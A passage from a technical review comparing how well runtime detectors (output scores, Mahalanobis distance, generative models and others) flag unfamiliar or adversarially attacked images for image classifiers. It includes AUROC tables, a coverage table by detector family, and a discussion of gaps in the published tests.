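| ASH | 0.2% | 70.0% | 60.9% | 8.5% |
| ViM | 5.2% | 71.3% | 59.9% | 24.5% |
| KNN | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |

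Nearly all the logit-based detectors rated the PGD images as more normal than clean ones, because the attack had made the classifier extremely confident. The patch had much the same effect on these scores, even though people could plainly see it. Only the two Mahalanobis detectors had some success, and the ordinary one was no better than guessing on FGSM and DeepFool.

Lorenz and colleagues used Grad-CAM to examine what the attacks changed. Grad-CAM marks the regions of an image that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. For many DeepFool images, these regions were almost the same before and after the attack, which fits the weak results of every detector in the DeepFool column.

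The ranking changed with the dataset here too. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the softmax score had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on both patches (74.7% vs. 69.9%) and DeepFool (86.9% vs. 79.6%). Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to do well on either attacks or natural shifts, but rarely on both. The BROAD results mostly fit this pattern, although the last-layer Mahalanobis distance on the ViT came close to doing well on both, with 97.4% on new classes and 74.8% on attacks.

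### Coverage by family

The next table combines these comparisons with the results for each family in the earlier sections. "Good" means the better methods in a family separated most of the abnormal images from normal ones, and "poor" means even those methods did not. "Uneven" means results were good in some cases and poor in others, depending on the dataset, network or attack. "Hardly tested" marks cells with few or no results.

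| Family | New classes, far | New classes, near | Strong noise, blur or weather | Computer-generated images | Several known classes | Attacks that ignore the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Feature distances | Good | Uneven | Good | Uneven | Poor | Uneven |
| Comparing predictions | Uneven | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Uneven |
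| Generative models | Uneven | Uneven | Uneven | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Uneven |
| Training on abnormal examples | Good | Uneven | Poor | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Uneven |
| Separate vision models | Good | Uneven | Good | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Uneven |
| Batch and stream tests | Good | Hardly tested | Good | Hardly tested | Hardly tested | Uneven |

The "good" results are concentrated in the columns for new classes that look very different and for severe damage to the image. People would also notice these cases most easily. For batch tests, "good" assumes that enough images have changed. Detectors trained on abnormal examples have uneven results on attacks, mainly because they can do well on the attack they trained on and fail on others.

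A method marked "poor" can still be the best available. Output scores had an AUROC of only about 70% on images containing several classes, but no other single score did better. Each mark describes a whole family of methods, so it can't replace a test on the operator's own network.

### Gaps in the tests

None of the four comparisons includes a printed patch, which an attacker could stick on a road sign. Lorenz and colleagues used a patch that exists only in the image file. A printed patch also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, which could make it easier or harder to detect. Only the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues includes rotated images as attacks.

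Large images remain a weakness of the attack detectors. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the detectors only on images up to 64 by 64 pixels, and DNR already took too much computation to train at that size. For ImageNet, they rely on figures from other papers. LID caught 82% of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of about 14.5%. NIC detected attacks well but raised false alarms on 14.6% of normal images with a ResNet-50. Aldahdooh and colleagues list high-resolution images and attacks unknown to the detector among the open problems.

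There is also little evidence on transformers. BROAD includes one, and several detectors ranked very differently on it than on the ResNet-50. Lorenz and colleagues tested a transformer, but the published results for it are identical to those for a ResNet-18 on another dataset, so at least one of the columns must be wrong. The other two comparisons used only convolutional networks.

All four comparisons cover only classification. A system that estimates distances or outlines every pedestrian can fail on only part of an image, and a single score for the whole image may miss this. Ferreira and colleagues note that they tested monitors on stored images rather than inside a complete system. They recommend using a simulator next, to see whether an alarm prevents an accident.

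The comparisons also test each kind of abnormal image separately. In use, a camera may capture an unknown object in fog, or an attacked image through a dirty lens. Fog lowers a classifier's confidence and a PGD attack raises it, so a score that detects each one separately could rate an image with both as normal.
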